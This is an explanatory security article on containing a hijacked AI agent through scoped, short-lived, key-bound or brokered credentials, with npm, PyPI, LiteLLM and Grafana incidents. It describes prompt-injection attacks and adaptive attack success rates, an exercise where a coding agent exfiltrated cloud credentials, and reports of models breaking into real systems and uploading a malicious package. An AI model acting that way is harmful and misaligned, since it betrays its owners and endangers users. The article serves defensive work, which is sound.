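# Credentials that limit the damage when an AI agent is hijacked

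## What an attacker can do with a hijacked agent's credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that send an email, query a database, edit a file or publish software. Many of these actions take place on somebody else's service, which requires a credential, such as a password, an API key or a signed token, as proof that a request is authorized. The agent's owner therefore has to give it credentials, and the easiest ones to give are the owner's own.

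An attacker has hijacked an agent once the attacker chooses every action it takes, whatever the cause. The attacker can then use every credential the agent holds. Security engineers can try to prevent the hijack, and they can also arrange the credentials so that a successful hijack does little harm. They call the second approach containment or blast-radius reduction. It is older than language models and applies just as well to a build server running malicious code.

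### Identity, permission and scope

A service that receives a request has to check who sent it (authentication) and whether the sender is allowed to do what it requests (authorisation). A hijacked agent still passes authentication. Its requests come from the right program with valid signatures, and the logs show the expected name. Stronger proof of identity therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the agent, so limits on the harm have to come from authorisation.

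Many agents hold bearer tokens, credentials that work for anyone who has a copy. A token's scope is the set of actions and targets it permits. On npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, a token might permit new releases of every package in an account or of only one. Most tokens also have an expiry date, and the owner or the service can revoke (cancel) a token before then.

An agent restricted to a few tools can still do damage if nothing limits how it uses them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a refund tool from authorizing a refund of a particular sum to a particular account. The paper audits the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three restrict which tools an agent has, but none of them, by default, checks the values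 in a call against a policy before carrying it out. Developers can add that check themselves. In a demonstration on LangChain with a mock merchant, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. The toolkit carried it out because it checked only that the account number was in the correct format. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

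### Prompt injection and why designers should assume it works

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in data the agent will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. The user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked for that too. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a particular victim. For an agent that maintains software, the hidden text could be in a bug report or in the documentation of a package the project uses.

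Researchers have proposed many defences, and most performed very well in the papers that introduced them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them, some aimed at injections and some at jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. They objected that earlier tests mostly replayed a fixed list of known attacks, while real attackers adapt. So they built attacks in which a program repeatedly proposes a piece of text, scores how close it came to success, and uses the score to propose a better one. They also held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

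Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Two of the defences rely only on wording: Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Separate detector programs, which try to spot an injection before the model acts on it, did hardly better; the most resistant of the four still let through 71%. On a subset of cases that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people, collectively, in all of them. Many of the successful injections looked harmless, such as one saying that a new company policy required the agent to log each rescheduled meeting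 by deleting a certain file.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and did not measure how much effort a successful attack takes, and the models they attacked are now old. The figures from 2026 are better, but they vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, has turned 1,804 of the contestants' injections into a benchmark of 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. However, these attacks are fixed, and Anthropic warns that such benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

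Gray Swan also trained an adaptive attacker, which got through at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios when allowed 200 attempts at each. Anthropic then switched on its probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for anything resembling an injected instruction. The share of successful attempts fell from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success only fell from 38 to 36. The number of scenarios is the relevant measure for an owner who cares whether a persistent attacker gets in at all.

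These results have two large qualifications. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, which Anthropic describes as a highly permissive threat model, since real attackers rarely know the target so well. Also, in the runs without probes, all the successful attacks came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A safety classifier diverts requests that resemble hacking to that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The newest model may therefore be much harder to hijack than the full product that owners deploy. Browser agents did better, with no successful attack in any of 110 scenarios when all safeguards were on, although those attacks had first been written against an older model.

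Many agents also run on cheaper models than the flagships. Mellafe Zuvic reports that, across 27 models, when the injection posed as a necessary step in the user's task, the 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagships. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, direct injections seldom worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times.

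Even a low success rate can also leave an agent at risk when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Fable 5.1's result on the Gray Swan benchmark amounts to five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. At that rate, an attacker who sent a thousand emails would have about an even chance of at least one hijack, if each attempt were independent and equally likely to work. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

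The best counterargument is that there have been few incidents so far. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications, but Coker (2026) describes incidents as limited in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, concedes that the best-known examples are research demonstrations and that no company has yet suffered an enterprise-wide catastrophe. The same article cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. The small number of incidents is evidence about how often attackers have tried, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with a broad token after succeeding.

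McKerchar recommends that companies "assume breach" of the model, as they learned to do with malware on office computers, and put the limits outside it. McKerchar also notes that pilot projects fail when the constraints leave an agent unable to do anything useful. A credential design that ignores this will soon be abandoned. But the strength of a limit outside the model does not depend on how often new attacks on the model succeed.

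The limit on harm does not depend on the cause of the hijack. Mellafe Zuvic points out that an injected instruction and a backdoor planted in the model during training both lead to a proposed tool call. The limit is also the same if the model acts against its owner unprompted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems. The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has a section on the propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries.

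### Remote and resident attackers

Much of what follows depends on where an attacker uses the credential. A remote attacker copies the credential and uses it from another machine. A resident attacker acts through the hijacked agent or job, where the credential is already in use, and never needs to see it. In McKerchar's words, "A compromised agent doesn’t need a secret to abuse an API."

A company can keep its tokens in a separate process that adds them to the agent's requests, which leaves a remote attacker no token to copy. Alternatively, the service can reject requests from unfamiliar machines, so a copied token does not work elsewhere. Neither measure stops a resident attacker, who sends requests through the hijacked agent, because those requests come from a familiar machine and receive the token as usual.

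Residence also has drawbacks for the attacker. The agent's tools limit what a resident attacker can do, the agent's logs record it, and access may end when the session does. A remote attacker can wait for a holiday weekend, work at any speed or sell the token. But if the agent can both read its token and reach the internet, a resident attacker can have it send the token out and become a remote attacker as well. Access can also outlast the session, because some agents keep a long-term memory. McKerchar compares a poisoned entry in that memory to a backdoor that loads every time the agent starts. If the owner revokes the old token and issues a new one to an agent whose memory is still poisoned, the attacker gets the new one too.

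### The damage bound

The most harm that an attacker can do with a credential, written D, has an upper limit that depends on six quantities:

D ≤ h × min(N, r × min(T, R), B)

- N is the number of targets within reach, for instance packages, mailboxes or customer records.
- r is the number of harmful actions the attacker can take per minute.
- T is the number of minutes until the credential expires, counted from the start of the attack.
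- R is the number of minutes, from the same moment, until someone revokes it.
- B is a cap on the number of actions, if the service enforces one. Without a cap, B is infinite and drops out.
- h is the harm done by one action.

The attack lasts at most min(T, R) minutes, until the credential expires or is revoked, so the attacker can take at most r × min(T, R) actions. The attacker also cannot harm more targets than are within reach, or exceed the cap. The smallest of these three counts sets the bound. Improving either of the other two does not lower it, so the formula is mainly useful for showing which limit to tighten.

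N is the easiest term to underestimate, because one credential often leads to another. Finding N means listing everything the first credential permits, adding any credentials those actions could obtain, and repeating the process for each new credential until nothing new turns up. For example, a token that can only edit the code in one repository can indirectly give an attacker access to a package registry. If the repository contains the script for a build job (an automated run that tests, builds or publishes software) and that job holds a publishing token, an attacker who can edit the script can use the publishing token. N then includes every package that the publishing token covers.

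N counts distinct targets. This works for software publishing, where a second malicious version of a package adds little harm to the first. It works poorly for payments, because each new transfer out of the same account does more harm. N does not limit these repeated transfers, so the cap and the time limit have to limit the damage.

For stolen data, the formula's bound limits how much leaks but not how long the harm lasts. Revoking the credential stops an attacker from reading more, but nobody can recall what the attacker has already read, and a stolen customer list may do harm for years.

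The harm of one action varies as well. A poisoned package with ten million installations a week is a different matter from one that nobody uses. Setting h to the worst case keeps the inequality true but makes it loose. A tighter version ranks the targets by harm, h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ h₃ and so on, writes k for the smallest of the three counts, and adds up only the first k:

D ≤ h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ

A sensible attacker starts at the top of this list. Cutting k from 300 to 40 may therefore reduce the damage by a much smaller proportion than it reduces k, if the most popular package is among the 40 that remain.

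Finally, the attacker partly controls R. A burst of malicious releases attracts attention quickly, whereas a single inconspicuous one might go unnoticed for weeks. An R measured during a conspicuous attack is therefore too short for a patient attacker, who accepts a low r in exchange for a long R.

### The release agent

One example with fixed numbers lets us compare designs. A software maintainer uses an agent to prepare releases on npm. The maintainer's account can publish 300 packages. The agent's repository publishes 40 of them, and today's task is to release one. An attacker who has hijacked the agent can publish 30 malicious releases a minute (r), and someone revokes the credential after 150 minutes (R). All the numbers are illustrative, but r is close to the rate during the burst of releases in the attack on AntV, a family of charting packages, and R is close to the response time after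 the compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models.

For the baseline, assume that the maintainer has given the agent a bearer token for the whole account, valid for 90 days, and that the registry applies no cap. If the attack begins on the day of issue, T is 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes. Revocation comes long before that, so the attacker has 150 minutes, enough for 30 × 150 = 4,500 releases. There are only 300 packages to poison. The bound is

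D ≤ h × min(300, 4,500) = 300h

and the attacker reaches it in 300 ÷ 30 = 10 minutes. The revocation arrives 140 minutes after the last package has fallen. It makes no difference here whether the attacker is remote or resident, since the token works equally well from anywhere and the agent can publish anything that the token permits. The harm to people who install a poisoned package is part of h. If the malicious code also steals publishing tokens from their machines, N grows past 300, a kind of spread that the example sets aside.

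This token violates the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle is that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The agent needs to publish one package once today, but its token lets it publish any of 300 packages for three months.

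The rule is harder to follow with an agent than with the programs of 1975, because the language model decides on the steps as it goes, so the owner may not know beforehand what access they will require. With a broad token, the owner doesn't have to work that out. A token that fitted today's task exactly would lower the bound from 300h to h, but not to zero, because an agent that can publish the package can also publish a poisoned version of it.

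## Short-lived tokens and revocation

The release agent's baseline token stays valid for 90 days, and the attack ends after 150 minutes only because someone revokes the token. The owner could give the agent a token that expires sooner, or try to revoke the token faster. Expiry takes effect even if nobody has noticed the attack, while revocation depends on somebody noticing it and then finding every token the attacker holds.

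### How a token stops working

Expiry is simple because the issuer sets an end time and the service compares it with the clock. Revocation is harder because the cancellation has to reach every service that accepts the token. How long that takes depends on how each service checks tokens.

Some tokens are random strings that the service has to look up, in its own database or by asking the issuer, to find out whose they are and what they permit. Once the owner cancels a token, the next lookup fails. Many services save time by reusing a recent answer for a few minutes, so a cancelled token keeps working until that stored answer expires.

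Other tokens themselves contain the account, the scope, the end time and the issuer's digital signature. Any service that has the issuer's public key can check the signature offline, which is fast and works even when the issuer is down. However, the signature remains valid after the issuer cancels the token, so the token works until it expires unless the service also checks a list of cancelled tokens, which brings back the lookup. Without that check, R drops out of the damage bound and T alone limits the time. Some products offer both methods. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* describe session tokens that another gateway can look up at the issuer and that the issuer can also sign.

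Many systems combine the two methods by issuing a pair of tokens, as in OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving a program access to an account on another service. The access token lasts for minutes, and the program sends it with every request. The refresh token lasts for days or months, and the program sends it only to the issuer, in exchange for a new access token. The issuer looks up the refresh token each time, so revoking it stops renewals immediately. The last access token may still work until it expires. If access tokens last *a* minutes, the attack can continue for at most

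min(T, R) + a

minutes, where T and R now refer to the refresh token. Short access tokens therefore limit how long an attacker can carry on after a revocation. They do not limit the attack before it. For anyone who can renew, a 15-minute access token with a 90-day refresh token amounts to a 90-day credential.

Some issuers also replace the refresh token each time the program uses it, and treat reuse of an old one as a sign of theft. If a remote attacker has copied the refresh token, the attacker and the real program will eventually both present the same one, and the issuer will cancel the whole session. This check does not detect a resident attacker, because every renewal still comes from the real program.

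### npm's token reforms

GitHub, which runs the npm registry, has tightened its rules for npm tokens in several steps, starting with "granular" tokens, whose owners choose the permissions and expiry date. According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), from mid-October 2025 new granular tokens that can publish last seven days by default, down from 30, and 90 days at most; there was previously no maximum. On 5 November, GitHub applied the 90-day cap to existing tokens. Any token due to expire after 3 February 2026 would now expire on that date, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025).

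GitHub next revoked the older "classic" tokens, on 9 December instead of 19 November as first planned (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Since then, maintainers who log in from the command line have received a session token that expires after two hours. Publishing a release during those two hours still requires a second factor (2FA), such as a code from a phone or a hardware key.

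A build job or an unattended agent cannot supply a second factor, so GitHub kept an option, off by default, that lets a granular token skip it. The release agent's baseline token uses this option and lasts 90 days, the longest npm still allows.

GitHub's latest step restricts what these tokens can do besides publishing. Since 31 July 2026, a token that skips the second factor can no longer create or delete tokens, change who maintains a package, or manage an organisation's members, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*. The advance notice, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), also listed generating recovery codes and changing the account's password, email address or second factor. All of these actions now require a person with a second factor.

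In effect, these restrictions say that a credential should not be able to create more credentials. If a stolen token can create a second token, the attacker can renew their access every 90 days. Revoking the first token leaves the second one working, so the owner would have to trace every token created from the first. Some of the forbidden actions create credentials less obviously. Adding a maintainer gives the attacker an account with its own password. Trusted publishing lets npm accept releases from a named build job without a stored token, so an attacker who changes its settings can name their own build job. Before July, the attacker in the release-agent example could have used one of the 150 minutes to add a maintainer account, and revoking the original token would not have ended the attack.

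The rule does not cover GitHub's own tokens, which an attacker can use to reach the same packages through their source code. An attacker with a publish-only token can also obtain other tokens by publishing a poisoned release. GitHub plans to end direct publishing with publish-only tokens too, in January 2027.

### When theft and use lie far apart

How much expiry helps depends on how long thieves wait. Suppose a token has a lifetime L, an attacker copies it when it is already s minutes old, and the attacker first uses it g minutes later. The time left for the attack is

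T = L − s − g

or zero if that is negative. If the attacker waits longer than the token has left to live, nothing happens at all. This is much better than a smaller attack, and it requires no detection.

The most favourable case is a campaign from September 2025. Attackers altered build-job scripts in many open-source repositories so that the jobs sent their stored secrets, including PyPI publishing tokens, to an outside server. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, discovered the thefts and named the campaign GhostAction. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* describes the response. A GitGuardian employee reported one affected project on 5 September, and a colleague emailed the wider findings later that day. The email went to spam, and PyPI's security engineer found it on 10 September. On 15 September the engineer told the affected maintainers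 by email that PyPI had invalidated their tokens. PyPI found no sign that the attackers had used the tokens on PyPI.

The attackers held working tokens for days and apparently didn't use them. Tokens that lasted 15 minutes would have expired long before anyone opened the spam folder. Nobody outside the campaign knows why the tokens went unused. The attackers may have wanted other secrets from the same build jobs, in which case PyPI was lucky, and attackers who intended to publish to PyPI would not have waited.

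The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 involved a shorter gap. On 19 March, attackers planted malicious code in Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security (Snyk, *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*). LiteLLM's build jobs ran Trivy, and the scanner could read the project's fixed credentials for publishing to PyPI because all the build steps shared one environment (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The first poisoned version of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC. The attackers seem to have uploaded it directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process (LiteLLM, 2026, *Security Update*).

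The attackers were therefore remote, and they used a token they had copied at most about five days earlier. A two-hour token would probably have expired before the upload, unless they stole it shortly beforehand. A seven-day token, npm's current default, might well have still worked for them.

Once the malicious versions were uploaded, token expiry no longer mattered. PyPI's *Incident Report* counts more than 119,000 downloads of them, or almost 800 a minute. The first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. (LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is better because PyPI controls the quarantine and gives a breakdown of the time.) The same chain of thefts led to malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine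 by PyPI in that case, but it still took 3 hours 42 minutes.

These times run until the registry withdrew the release, not until the token was revoked. Revocation stops the attacker from publishing again, but a release that is already public keeps spreading until the registry removes it, and this spread is part of h. Two releases led to 119,000 downloads, so a token that worked for only a minute at the right moment would have allowed almost all of the harm.

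Some thieves also use stolen credentials within hours. Attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October 2026, and that version also stole credentials from the computers that installed it. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to find out which AI models the victims' accounts could run.

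### When the whole attack takes minutes

On 19 May 2026 an attacker took over an npm account that maintained 547 packages, including AntV. The attacker used it to publish about 640 malicious versions of some 320 packages in under half an hour.

Published estimates of how long the burst lasted range from 22 minutes to an hour. The most detailed evidence is in OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Compromises AntV and 322 Other NPM Packages* (2026), which draws on the publication times of every package in npm's records. The first wave of 317 versions ran from 01:39:31 to 01:56:46 UTC. After a nine-minute pause, 314 more followed between 02:05:59 and 02:06:05. The whole burst took about 27 minutes.

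The 27 minutes from npm's records are the most reliable figure for the length of the burst. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) gives 22 minutes because it starts the burst at 01:44, about five minutes late, and ends it at the same time as npm's records. Snyk's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV* (2026) also gives 22 minutes, although its own timeline runs from 01:39 to 02:06. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions* (2026), published while the company was still investigating, gives an hour, from 01:56 to 02:56. That start time is about when npm's records show the first wave ending. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the same counts as Socket and also about an hour.

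Over the 27 minutes, the attacker published an average of 24 versions a minute, slightly fewer than the 30 in the release-agent example. The second wave was much faster, at about 50 a second. At that rate, an attacker could poison the example's 300 packages in six seconds, too quickly for any practical expiry time to interrupt.

Weekly downloads per package ranged from none to almost three million, according to OpenSourceMalware. The twelve most popular packages account for more than half of the roughly 16 million weekly downloads at risk. At 30 releases a minute, an attacker who starts with those twelve could compromise them all in 24 seconds. Stopping the attack after that would protect hundreds of packages but less than half of the downloads.

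npm's 90-day cap had been in force for months by then, and it made no difference. Nor could revocation have helped much. Socket's scanners flagged the malicious versions quickly, with a median delay of 6.7 minutes, but Snyk puts the first reports by researchers at about 02:18, twelve minutes after the last release. Later that day, npm cancelled every publishing token that skipped the second factor, across the whole registry, according to VPN Central's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026). Some projects' automated releases stopped working as a result. The reset may have protected other accounts, because the malware searched its victims' machines for exactly this kind of token and used any it found to publish more poisoned packages. A program that uses a stolen token as soon as it finds it leaves no gap for expiry to exploit.

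### Missed tokens

Revocation has a weakness of its own: it has to be complete. If an attacker holds several credentials, and their owner revokes them after R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ minutes, the attack can continue until the last of them is gone:

R = max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

Quickly revoking most of a hijacked agent's credentials does little good if one is missing from the list of credentials to revoke. The attacker can keep using that one until it expires.

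On 11 May 2026, poisoned packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, stole credentials from the build machines of Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the company replaced every credential it believed the attackers had taken, but it overlooked one. Sixty hours after the theft, an attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's code repositories, including private ones, and demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company found no evidence that the attacker had accessed customers' production systems.

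Grafana Labs' security team suspended the credential about 60 hours after its first misuse. The team did not know about the attack for the first 49 of those hours, and learned of it from the attacker's published demand for money. After confirming the compromise, the team stopped relying on a list of suspects and suspended every GitHub application the company used, which took about three and a half hours. A company can do this without knowing what the attacker holds, but it interrupts everybody's work. Grafana Labs now requires its repositories to obtain short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens from a central service.

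Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces LiteLLM's October 2026 failure to 27 May, when someone at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. Colleagues noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the commit.

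The key could not publish anything by itself. But the agents on the platform needed to propose code changes on GitHub, so the company had given the platform a token from the GitHub organisation owner's account, without narrowing its scope. The attacker extracted that token and gained control of every repository. Sensitive changes on GitHub normally require a fresh second factor, but Wang explains that this type of token is exempt because the user supplied the second factor when creating it. npm had closed a similar gap in July.

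The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on the evening of 10 October, the attacker ran build jobs that sent out the secrets stored in two repositories, and so obtained two engineers' tokens. On 21 October the attacker overrode the protections on the release process, pointed it at a lookalike repository, and published a poisoned version at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI quarantined it an hour and 43 minutes later. The security company Wiz, cited by Martin, estimates that users had downloaded it about 49,000 times by then.

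After the attack in March, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing so that its releases no longer depended on a stored PyPI token. The attacker in October didn't need a token, because controlling the repositories was enough to make the release process publish the malicious code.

Expiry would have made up for both oversights if the lifetimes had been short enough. With a 90-day limit, the master key would have expired by 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it. The credential at Grafana Labs would have needed a lifetime of less than 60 hours. Long maximum lifetimes like those npm introduced therefore help mainly against forgotten keys, and much less against thieves who return within a week.

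After a break-in, the safe procedure is to cancel every credential before issuing new ones, and to accept that nothing works in between. The Trivy compromise that led to the first LiteLLM attack was the second break-in at Trivy within weeks. After the first, the maintainers replaced their credentials over several days instead of all at once. SecurityWeek quotes their explanation that the attacker could have used a token that was still valid to steal the replacements.

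Attackers have also begun to write malware that deletes files when a stolen token is revoked. Unit 42 found that the malware in the TanStack attack installed a background program that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home directory. Snyk found a similar monitor in the AntV malware and recommends removing it before revoking any tokens. This order protects the victim's files but lengthens R, since the attacker can use the token during the clean-up. Snyk warns that an expired token may also set off the monitor, so short-lived tokens do not avoid this risk.

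### The release agent with a short-lived token

Suppose the maintainer replaces the release agent's 90-day token with one that expires after 15 minutes but still covers all 300 packages. The attacker begins as soon as the agent receives it. At 30 releases a minute, the attacker can publish 30 × 15 = 450 times, and the bound is

D ≤ h × min(300, 450) = 300h

which is no better than before. A token that expires after 5 minutes allows 150 releases, so the bound falls to 150h. In general, expiry lowers the bound only if T is less than N ÷ r, the time the attacker needs to reach every target, which is 10 minutes here.

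| Lifetime of the account-wide token | Minutes available to the attacker | Releases possible | Packages poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 150 (until revocation) | 4,500 | 300 |
| 2 hours | 120 | 3,600 | 300 |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 450 | 300 |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 5 minutes, but the agent can renew it | 150 (until revocation) | 4,500 | 300 |

The short-lived tokens do much better against a remote attacker who copies a token and comes back the next day. That attacker still gets 300 packages with the 90-day token but none with the 15-minute token.

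The last row of the table is the most important one for agents. An agent's task may take hours, and nobody wants to log in again every five minutes, so developers usually let the agent renew its token automatically. An attacker who controls the agent can then do the same. Each renewal moves T further into the future, until it drops out of the formula:

D ≤ h × min(N, r × R, B)

If R is 150 minutes and there is no cap, the bound returns to 300h. If the registry checks signed tokens offline, revocation can take up to five more minutes to take effect.

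The maintainer can avoid this by issuing a single token just before the release and giving the agent no means of renewing it. That works when only one short step of the task needs the credential, but an agent that needs access all day must be able to renew its token. If that agent can read the refresh token, a hijacker can copy it and keep renewing from another machine after the agent has shut down.

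## Tokens tied to a key or kept outside the agent

Two methods can keep a remote attacker from using a copied token. In holder binding, the issuer ties the token to a private key, so that the token works only for a program that can sign with that key. Alternatively, the owner can keep the token in a separate process, called a credential broker, which adds it to the agent's requests. Both methods do much less against a resident attacker, who doesn't need a copy.

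### How DPoP ties a token to a key

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard way to do this for OAuth tokens. The program that wants a token first creates a key pair: a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it can show to anyone. Only the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check one. The rest takes four steps:

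1. The program asks the issuer for a token and attaches a proof, which is a short signed statement that includes the public key.
2. The issuer checks the signature and ties the token to the public key, for example by writing a hash of the key (a short fingerprint) into the token.
3. For every request to a service, the program signs a new proof. This one also contains the method of the request (such as GET to read or POST to send data), the address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token.
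4. The service checks that the signature is valid, the method and address match the request, the time is recent, the hash matches the token, and the key in the proof is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, the service refuses the request.

An attacker who finds the token in a log file cannot sign a proof without the private key, and a proof signed with a different key fails the last check. If the log also contains an old proof, that proof works only for the same method and address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the service counts it as recent. A service can also store the random identifiers and accept each one only once. Fett and colleagues note that this isn't always feasible when several servers answer at one address and share no records.

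The proof does not cover the body of the request, which for a software release would include the code. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the scheme simple and rely on the encrypted connection to protect it.

DPoP can also protect refresh tokens. If a program has no credentials of its own at the issuer, the issuer must tie its refresh token to the key, so every renewal requires a proof. The issuer can do this even if the access tokens remain ordinary bearer tokens, which helps when the services don't support DPoP yet. A thief can then use a copied access token until it expires but cannot renew it.

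However, a service that doesn't support DPoP will most likely ignore the binding and accept the token as a bearer token, so a thief needs to find only one such service to use a stolen token.

The program that signs the proof also fills in the time, so an attacker who briefly controls the program can have it sign proofs dated next week and send them out with the token. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them elsewhere, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. If npm accepted DPoP in this basic form, a hijacker of the release agent would need only 300 signatures, one for each package's address, all dated within the same ten minutes of a holiday weekend.

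To prevent this, the service can supply an unpredictable value, called a nonce, that the next proofs must include, so nobody can sign them before the service issues it. Without nonces, the prepared proofs work only until the access token expires, because each contains that token's hash. Fett and colleagues therefore advise issuers that don't use nonces to keep access tokens short-lived.

### Mutual TLS and keys in hardware

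With mutual TLS, the client proves it holds a private key when it connects, instead of in each request. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves it has the matching private key. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues specify how an issuer ties a token to that certificate. The service then compares the certificate on the connection with the one tied to the token.

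Mutual TLS protects the whole request, including the body, and uses no separate proofs that an attacker could prepare in advance. Its main drawback is that browsers handle client certificates awkwardly, which is one reason for developing DPoP. An agent running on a server doesn't have that problem, so mutual TLS may suit it better.

Either method fails if the attacker can copy the private key along with the token. An agent that can run commands can often read the files of the account it runs under, and a key in one of those files is no safer than a token. The owner can instead keep the key in a security chip or a similar module, which signs on request but never releases the key.

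Even then, according to Fett and colleagues, an attacker who can run code inside the client can obtain new proofs for as long as the client is online. The attacker can use them on the victim's machine or pass them to another. Storing the key in hardware therefore stops an attacker from keeping it after losing control of the agent, but not from using it before then.

### Credential brokers

Holder binding requires changes at the issuer and at every service, but a credential broker works with the bearer tokens that services already issue. The agent sends its request to the broker without the secret. If the broker allows the request, it adds the secret, forwards the request to the service and returns the response to the agent. Anthropic describes this arrangement in its documentation for companies that need extra security.

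Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how an agent leaked credentials it could read. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation, because the instruction did come from the user.

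The web version of Claude Code runs each session in an isolated sandbox that contains no real GitHub credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that git, the standard program for recording and sharing versions of code, instead logs in to a proxy with a credential of limited scope. The proxy checks that credential and what the git command would do, for instance whether it uploads only to the branch configured for the session. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub. An attacker can still copy the limited credential, but the proxy's checks apply to whoever uses it.

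GitHub built a broker into Agentic Workflows, its product for running agents inside build jobs. Everything in a build job normally shares one environment, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent could search configuration files, logs and the records of running programs for secrets. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container, behind a firewall. A gateway in a separate container holds the GitHub token, and a proxy holds the key to the language model.

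In this design, the agent can read from GitHub through the gateway but can only propose changes, such as a comment or a pull request (a proposed edit to the code). After the agent exits, a separate step discards proposals that exceed a set number or are of a type the owner has not allowed. It then removes secrets and unwanted content from the remaining proposals and passes them on.

Keeping secrets from a coding agent takes some work, because the agent needs the compilers and other tools on the machine. GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's whole file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This protection depends on covering every folder that contains a secret.

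A broker also collects secrets in one place. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker extracted the organisation owner's GitHub token from the platform that ran the company's agents. If anyone with the master key can get a secret from the broker, the owner has to protect that key at least as carefully as the secret.

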